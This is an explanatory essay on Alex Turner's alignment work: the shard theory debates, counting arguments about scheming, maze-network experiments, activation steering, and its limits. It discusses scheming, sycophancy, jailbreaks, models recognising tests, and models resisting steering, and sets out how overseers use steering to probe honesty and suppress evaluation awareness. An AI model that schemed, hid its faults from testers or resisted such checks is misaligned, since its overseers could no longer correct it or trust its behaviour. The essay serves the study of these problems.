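Turner tried the theory on a puzzle from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. The puzzle is how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, and it uses diamond because diamond is much easier to define than human welfare. Turner relaxed the goal to an AI that makes a lot of diamonds and may have other goals too. He planned to give the AI a concept of diamond through general training, then reward it around diamonds early on so that a diamond shard forms. He expected the AI to protect the shard once it understood its own training, because losing the shard would mean fewer diamonds.

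Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied in October 2022. He argued that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, its trainers would have to reward it on other tasks, and that training would also give it other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He added that even the diamond-related shards might be directed at glitter, or at being near a diamond, instead of at diamonds existing.

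Soares's other main objection was about what happens when the AI reflects on its values. He pointed out that people who could not bring themselves to kill thousands of others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about people out of sight, or that the reluctance to kill face to face is the mistake. Soares argued that the result depends on how a mind resolves its internal conflicts, and that the most strongly felt value does not always prevail.

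He also complained that Turner had replaced the puzzle with an easier one. Turner had done so openly. He thought a pure diamond maximizer was an unnatural thing to aim for, and that the realistic counterpart was an AI whose goals include really helping people.

That is a fair answer to the complaint about the puzzle, but the point about reflection is harder to answer. An AI will protect its diamond shard only if that shard already has enough influence when the AI starts revising itself. Turner gives reasons in his plan to hope for this, but shard theory has no rule for how shards bargain, so it cannot predict which shards would survive.

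### Miller and the genes

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticized the theory's account of humans in a 6,000-word critique. He saw it as close to a "blank slate" view, in which experience determines almost everything. His main evidence was heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Values are heritable, and Miller argued that if genes set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up, but for behavioural traits it tends to rise. He also cited brain-imaging studies that found genetic influence on structure throughout the brain, including the cortex, whose fine detail shard theory treats as more or less random at first.

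Byrnes had a good answer to the point about age. He argued that people with similar innate reward systems should come to live similar lives, but that this takes time. He imagined a girl with an inborn sympathy for authoritarian ideas who grows up without hearing them. She is not authoritarian as a child, but by adulthood she has heard the arguments, and they appeal to her. He also thought that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly innate and that the fine detail is learned.

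Turner and Pope said they had never meant to defend a blank slate. One of them guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. They described shard theory as a claim about how genes influence values, which does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability.

The dispute about mechanism centred on the fear of death. Turner had argued that the genome cannot wire fear directly to the idea of death, because each person learns that idea and stores it in different neurons. Miller replied that genes do not have to locate the idea. They produce a slightly different animal, and if it survives better, the genes spread. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. He said that by Turner's logic, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina either.

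Turner agreed that evolution shapes animals to avoid danger. He made the narrower claim that genes cannot specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death. Miller's example of spiders doesn't refute this, because a spider's eyes can detect predators even if the spider has no concept of death. But Miller was right to warn that genes may be able to do this even if we cannot see how, since complex organs develop through thousands of interactions that nobody fully understands.

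### A theory or a frame?

On the reply to Miller, shard theory's account of human values fits almost any level of heritability short of extreme genetic determinism, so the level that researchers actually find gives it little support. Critics consider the theory too loose to test in other respects as well.

In *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but it does not deal with top-down influences that may make values less tied to the situations in which people learned them. For example, someone might read about a famine and decide to send money every month to people they will never meet, even though nobody has rewarded them for it. A defender could say that reasoning extended an older shard, perhaps one for fairness. But if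 a defender can always find a suitable shard afterwards, no behaviour counts against the theory.

The same problem affects the example of Bill. People sometimes miss a friend most when the friend is away, and a defender could explain that with a shard for absence. A real test would require researchers to state in advance which contexts activate which shard. That is very difficult in a person, but more practical in a small neural network, where researchers can inspect and alter the computations. Turner's team did this in 2023 with a network trained to solve mazes.

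In October 2024, Turner called shard theory "broadly correct". He regretted not setting out its claims as a list of propositions, which would have been easier to criticize and would have made his own mistakes easier to notice. He also wished he had called it the "shard frame", because "theory" had confused people. He still thought a formal theory was possible and hoped to supervise work on one. He wrote that he and Pope had never got far into the interesting parts because they had underestimated the work needed to explain the basic intuitions.

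He also found the idea a less natural fit for chatbots than for agents. It is easier to guess at the shards of a person, or of a network that navigates mazes, than at those of Google's Gemini. He still considered it a productive way to think about language models. If shard theory is a frame, it should be judged by its usefulness. Someone would have to say what would show it to be wrong before it could be called correct.

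### Why he left theory

Turner gave three reasons for moving to experiments at the end of 2022. AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was emotionally tired of arguing on LessWrong, the forum where he had published most of his ideas. And Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little.

Turner recalls Critch telling him that if he wanted people to accept his models of the world, he should "go and do something they don't know how to do", then show them and mention shard theory when someone asked how he had done it. On this advice, experiments were partly a way to get people to consider the theory, and Turner could follow the advice without thinking that shard theory was wrong.

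In a July 2022 retrospective on his doctorate, Turner had already judged that his power-seeking results would do little to make AI systems safe. He wrote that one of his mistakes was paying too much attention to seeming smart and defensible.

By October 2024 Turner had also played down the penalty for side effects that had led him to the theorems, writing that it had "not yet mattered" for advanced AI but might one day help to control AI agents. Between 2018 and 2021 he had expected the path to advanced AI to be longer and to run through robots and reinforcement learning in simulated games. On that path, it made sense to worry that a cleaning robot would smash vases because nobody had told it not to. A robot built on a language model might still break a vase through clumsiness, but Turner found it hard to imagine such a robot taking the request too literally.

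In March 2024 he extended this scepticism to the whole field in an essay arguing that many arguments for AI catastrophe are wrong. He mainly criticised a counting argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training only to gain power later. The argument is that a huge number of goals would lead a model to behave well in training for strategic reasons, while few goals are the ones its designers intended, so a model that does well in training is probably a schemer.

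Turner answered that the same method gives a false prediction about ordinary learning. The vast majority of functions that fit a network's training data give nonsense on new inputs, so counting them would suggest that networks never generalize. Yet networks do generalize, because the result depends on which functions training tends to find. Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, had made a similar case shortly before. The same objection applies to using Turner's own theorems as forecasts, since they count reward functions in much the same way.

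Defenders of the counting argument, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replied that a proper count should favour simple solutions, and that such a count does not predict the failure to generalize. This makes the method defensible, but the defenders then have to show that scheming is simple compared with the alternatives, and they can't do that from the raw number of possible goals.

Turner argued that scaling up language models and lightly training them on human feedback was unlikely to produce schemers, and that policymakers should not act on bad arguments to the contrary. He did not claim that making AI safe is easy, and he excluded systems that companies deliberately train to act as autonomous agents.

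### The case for theory

The best reason to keep doing theory is that the most dangerous systems do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this argument in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway. He thought AI would kill everyone mostly in worlds where this cycle breaks down, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

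The cycle can break down because AI improves too fast for a second attempt, because a system hides its faults, or because nobody thinks to ask the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion power generator. The design works, and every test confirms it, but the user never asks whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. Training an AI on human approval can make such problems worse, because it rewards the AI for looking good to people who have missed the problem.

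This is a serious challenge to Turner's change of direction. Even if a method controls a small model perfectly in a thousand trials, that is little evidence about a stronger model that can recognize a trial and behave differently outside it. A theory of why the method works might at least show where it would stop working.

But Wentworth's argument supports theory only if the theory is about the right kind of system. Turner's theory had assumed optimal agents, and his cleaning-robot examples were based on a future that did not arrive. Theorists also have to extrapolate to systems they have never seen, with fewer chances than experimenters to discover that they are wrong. Experiments can be more than crude trial and error, since researchers can use them to find out how a network makes decisions, which theorists also need to know.

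### Leaving Google, and one chance in three

Turner had joined Google DeepMind by November 2023 and was still doing experimental research there in 2025. By his own account, he left in 2026 because Google signed a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and his decision had nothing to do with research methods. He had spent months trying to prevent this, organizing a petition that about 250 colleagues signed and writing a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language. In July he published an essay explaining that he could not stay in good conscience.

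Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports that Turner stood down in June over concerns similar to those of Jacob Coxon, who had warned that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Turner may well share that fear, but his own detailed account gives a different impression and is better evidence of why he left.

He does think the danger is large. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he wrote in a *Guardian* opinion essay on September 14 that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three, without giving a time frame in that passage. On October 23, at a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he also put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three.

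These are different events. An AI could take control without killing everyone, and it could do so after 2036. If AI must take over to kill everyone, both figures can be exact only if almost every takeover kills everyone within the decade. One in three is more likely a round number for a strong general worry. Turner reportedly called the October figure an intuitive judgment based on his experience in AI safety, not the output of a formal model.

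Turner's reasons concern how companies build AI. EconoTimes reports him saying that researchers may struggle to predict what emerges from large training runs, or to keep the resulting systems aligned with human intentions. The Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) reports the same warning and also mentions the race between companies and the use of AI to oversee AI.

This is consistent with his 2024 essay, which rejected particular arguments and did not cover systems trained to act on their own. In October he spoke of systems becoming more capable and more autonomous. He proposed slowing only the largest training runs at the leading companies, to give safety researchers more time. Smaller developers could continue, including an Indian start-up that makes an assistant for farmers.

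## The maze network and steering vectors, 2023 to 2026

Turner's first experiment after leaving theory was a search for shards, in the form of several goals that a trained network pursues in different contexts. He proposed and supervised the project, in which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a small network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023).

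The network came from the same earlier research as the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. It receives an image of the whole maze and, at each step, moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

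### Predicting where the mouse goes

The team studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reaches a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. They fitted a statistical model to three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the maze's paths. The model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always predicting success would be right 71.4% of the time, so the model made over a third fewer errors.

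Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking whether the mouse's straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for walking distance. For an agent that simply maximized discounted reward, only the number of steps should count. Turner reasoned from shard theory that cheese that looks close should activate cheese-seeking more strongly, and the data supported this. The team also expected the mouse to be less drawn to cheese when choosing at forks far from the corner, because it had found all its training cheese near there. An early analysis showed the opposite, which the team later attributed to a statistical artefact.

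### One number and a cheese vector

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The maze network has 32,768 of them at its halfway point, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The team looked through the channels and found 11 in which the positive values moved with the cheese.

To test these channels, they replaced the activations in them with activations recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, though not only that.

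The team then set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5, compared with a usual value of about 0.6 at the cheese. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the route to the top right. For the largest mazes, one researcher roughly estimated that editing about 11 activations would succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

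Turner's other idea was the cheese vector. To compute it, the team placed the mouse at its starting square, ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. If a network had only two activations, say (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1).

They then subtracted this vector at every square the mouse might visit. This must work at the starting square because it gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. It was not guaranteed to work at other squares, but across 100 mazes the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 81% to 3%. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so subtracting the vector did not simply disrupt the network.

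Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, which is hard to explain if the vector represents a desire for cheese. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another, unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the network. If so, adding it would only signal the presence of cheese that the network could already detect.

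A commenter raised a similar doubt about channel 55, suggesting that it might hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is rather than its motivation to get there. Turner answered that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, and that this channel is part of whatever draws the mouse towards the cheese. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the edits weak evidence for shards, because an agent with a single goal and a map would also go to the wrong place if someone altered its map.

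The better evidence is that the same network pursues cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, partly depending on how close the cheese looks. But a single circuit that weighs distances could produce this pattern without separate shards. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later extended the work to mazes with several targets. It found that the network selected targets mainly through regions of strongly negative activation, which became much more positive as the agent collected items. The network did not develop specialised channels.

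### Activation addition

After seeing the cheese vector work on a few mazes in January 2023, Turner gave a 60% chance that similar arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% in early March, when some other vectors failed in the maze network, and raised it to 65% five days later, after getting more results and learning of related work.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes an output from these lists and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and the model turns its final value into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the stream, researchers can also add their own numbers to it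 between two layers.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call their method activation addition, or ActAdd. One of the examples they published for GPT-2-XL works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and record the residual stream just before layer 6.
2. Do the same for "Hate", and subtract these activations from those for "Love". The result is the steering vector.
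3. Multiply the vector by a coefficient, here 5.
4. Run the model on "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add the multiplied vector to the residual stream at the first few tokens, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

The new activations are h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h comes from the user's prompt, h₊ from "Love" and h₋ from "Hate", and c is the coefficient. The model continued the sentence with "you're a coward" without steering and "you're a wonderful person" with it. The researchers picked the most striking of three attempts for such demonstrations.

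The steering vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", with a coefficient of 10 at layer 20, is nearly ten times the size of the activations it is added to. GPT-2-XL still writes recognizable English with this vector added, or with a random vector of the same size. The random vector doesn't make the text angry, so the vector's direction matters as well as its size.

ActAdd also differs from adding an extra word to the prompt. When the team took the difference between the model's initial representations of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20, the text became barely angrier, if at all. Most of the effect depends on what the earlier layers compute from the two words.

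### How well it worked

The October 2024 version of the paper reports tests on several models. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that follows. A wedding vector reduced GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 12.5% on sentences from wedding-related documents and by 0.6% on others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence reduced it by 11% on the wedding-related sentences but raised it by 13.2% on the others. At the best layer, more than 90% of steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

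For sentiment, the team had two of Meta's models, OPT and Llama 3, continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. For toxicity, the models continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. In both cases the steering vector was "Love" minus "Hate" or its reverse.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | ActAdd |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Negative review, positive continuation | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Negative review, positive continuation | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
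| Positive review, negative continuation | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% |
| Positive review, negative continuation | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |

Turner and colleagues describe ActAdd's result for turning negative reviews positive as the best yet, but that claim depends on using the newer Llama 3. On OPT, a rival method called PREADD succeeded more often than ActAdd (62.4% against 56.4%), though PREADD's text was much less fluent. ActAdd also reduced fluency, slightly in the toxicity test on Llama 3 but by a factor of two or more in the sentiment tests on OPT.

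Activation steering beat prompting on OPT, but OPT had not been trained to follow instructions. Prompting it to be less toxic raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, and prompting it to be positive made it less positive. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that steering would beat prompting on models trained to follow instructions.

To check for side effects, the team had GPT-2-XL complete 29,774 general-knowledge sentences, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. The wedding vector made almost no difference to its accuracy. The team did not test whether steering harms reasoning.

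Several vectors failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the model producing insults, and a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced garbled text about weddings. The team searched for an hour without finding a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French. Another vector, made from statements placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France, sometimes led GPT-2-XL to direct tourists to Italy. Neither that vector nor the anger vector worked on the larger Llama 1.

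Turner popularized steering vectors but was not the first to use them. Nishant Subramani and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for vectors that made GPT-2 produce chosen sentences. They found each vector by gradient descent, whereas ActAdd only requires running the model on each prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful. Researchers had also been adding "smile vectors" to image generators since 2016.

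### Llama 2 and the argument about baselines

A vector made from one pair of prompts also reflects whatever else differs between them. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, reduced this problem in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging over many pairs.

For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they used multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer. They ran the model on each question twice, once ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the other letter, and subtracted the second run's activations at that letter from the first's. They added the average difference at every token after the user's prompt to make the model more sycophantic, or subtracted it to make the model less so. The vectors also changed the model's answers to open-ended questions.

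In *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, Turner argued that the method worked better than fine-tuning (further training on examples) or putting examples in the prompt. He also expected its benefits to add to those of fine-tuning. He compared the model to a hungry person who has learned always to turn towards the doughnut shop at a junction. Rewarding that choice again teaches nothing more, but putting the person in the mood they have near the doughnuts could still increase their appetite.

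Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, asked how Turner knew that fine-tuning couldn't have done as much. Greenblatt guessed that Meta had not trained Llama 2 against obvious sycophancy. The experiment could not settle this, because fine-tuning and steering each reduced sycophancy in the written answers to about zero, which left no room for the combination to do better. The two did combine to increase sycophancy, though few people want to do that.

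The comparison with prompting had a worse problem, because examples of non-sycophantic answers appeared to make the larger of the two Llama 2 models more sycophantic. One of the researchers agreed that the prompts suited the comparison poorly and said the team should repeat it with better ones. A fair test needed a model that followed prompts well and a serious attempt at prompting it.

### The Gemini result

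At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to use steering vectors to make Gemini models more truthful. Computing a vector by averaging over pairs had worked on Gemini 1.0 but seemed not to work on Gemini 1.5, so they trained the vector with a method called BiDPO. BiDPO keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely and the incorrect one less likely, while subtracting it does the reverse.

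They trained a steering vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, raised it by 17.8 points while training thousands of times as many parameters. Some vectors raised accuracy by about 11 points with little harm to the model's other abilities. A team inside Google strongly preferred the steered model for its own task.

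Google then updated the models. On the second version, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but prompting with the 256 examples now reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. Combining the vector with LoRA no longer helped. The steered model's free-form answers became slightly worse. The team that had liked steering now strongly preferred an ordinary written instruction, and Turner and Kurzeja ended the project.

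The new models had become much better at learning from examples in the prompt, while the vector was no weaker than before. In hindsight, Turner thought the first version's poor performance had misled the researchers. Some of the early success was also false, because the researchers had accidentally reversed the answer key of another test, HaluEval, on which the vector had seemed to help models recognize made-up answers. They also concluded that TruthfulQA was a low-quality test, so the vector may have taught the model to spot patterns in the questions rather than to be more truthful.

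In January 2025, Turner listed this among his mistakes. He had thought that a model has a truthful mode that is not always fully active, and that a vector could activate it more strongly. He called the outcome slight evidence against shard theory and against his understanding of how models work, and conceded that "Ryan Greenblatt was more right than I was about this matter". "Slight" seems right, because a good prompt might activate a truthful mode just as well as a vector. The result is stronger evidence against using steering to raise benchmark scores, and Turner gave up on steering for that purpose.

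Turner also mentored the researchers who developed gradient routing, a 2024 method that controls which parts of a network learn from which training data, so that developers can later remove an unwanted ability by disabling one part. At Google DeepMind, he worked on consistency training until September 2025. This method trains a model to respond to a prompt the same way whether or not the prompt includes a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's safety training) or text that invites the model to flatter the user.

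### Where steering stands

Other researchers have since found much the same ranking as the Gemini project. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods for steering two of Google's smaller open models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. A user who can prompt a model therefore has little reason to edit its activations.

Steering is also unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that it can push some answers the wrong way. In a later thesis, Braun (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the differences between the paired activations point in similar directions, which researchers can check before they use a vector. This makes sense because the method averages those differences. If one pair gives the difference (1, 0) and another gives (−1,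 0), the average is zero, and no single vector describes the behaviour.

A steering method that works on one model may not work on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the results varied substantially. They did not test ActAdd, but its failures on Llama 1 fit the same pattern.

Steering may be more useful in safety testing, where a tester often wants to change a model's behaviour without adding to the prompt. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) use a vector to produce a more honest alternative to a model's answer. A second model, acting as judge, can then compare the two answers, which may reveal subtle dishonesty that it would miss in the original alone. The vector only has to produce a useful comparison, so it doesn't matter much if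 a prompt would score higher on a benchmark.

Testers can also try to use steering vectors to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, much as Turner's team made the maze network ignore the cheese. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and a prompt assuring it that the situation is real might only make it more likely to suspect a test. But if the vector also changes something else in the model, the steering itself may cause any bad behaviour that follows.

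*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns researchers who rely on single vectors for this purpose to start planning for those vectors to fail. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which a person can notice and choose not to act on, and strong steering to a delusion. A vector weak enough to leave a capable model's thinking intact might also be weak enough for the model to overcome.

There is already some evidence of this. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. The rate is low, and the steering was meant to derail the answer, which makes it easier for a model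 to notice than a vector that only suppresses suspicion. But if resistance keeps growing with scale, steering will be least dependable on the largest models, which are also the ones that most need testing.
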